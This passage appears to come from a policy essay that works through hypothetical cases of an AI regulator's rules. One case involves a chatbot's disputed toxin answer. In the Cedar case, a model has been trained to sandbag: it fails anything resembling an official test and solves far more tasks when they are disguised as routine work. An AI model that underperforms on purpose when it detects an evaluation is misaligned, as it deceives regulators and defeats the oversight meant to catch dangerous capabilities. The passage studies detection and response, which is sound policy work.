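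*Birch*, a general chatbot, is the false-positive case. A journalist publishes a screenshot of it explaining how to make a toxin. Two teams get similar text from the released version in 8 of 10 attempts, and on day 3 the authority limits detailed chemistry answers to verified laboratories. The story spreads, and 40,000 people complain. A rule that counted complaints would take Birch offline, but the complaints all stem from the same screenshot, so the authority does not restrict the rest of the product.

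On day 12, chemists report that the instructions omit the hardest step and that an undergraduate textbook contains as much information. The authority lifts the limit. The table still produced a false positive, because the teams reproduced the text before anyone had established that it was dangerous. Students have had worse chemistry answers for nine days. If the text had been a working recipe, nine days without the limit could have done far more harm.

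*Cedar* is the case where the company games the test. The law restricts models that solve at least 15% of a set of hacking tasks, and Cedar solves 9%. Then one of the company's engineers tells the authority that the company trained Cedar to give up on anything resembling an official test. This is one unconfirmed signal, and the engineer might have a grudge, so the authority only opens an inquiry. The authority presents equivalent tasks as routine maintenance work, and Cedar solves 31%. An independent team using other tasks gets 28%. The authority then restricts Cedar's security features to vetted customers.

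The training records, which the developer had to preserve, confirm the engineer's account. They are evidence of deceit but not of a second danger, so without the rule on hidden evidence the authority would impose only the narrow limit. Under that rule, it suspends Cedar until outside testers have measured its abilities without relying on the company. If the engineer had kept quiet, the score of 9% would have stood and Cedar would have stayed on sale without restrictions.
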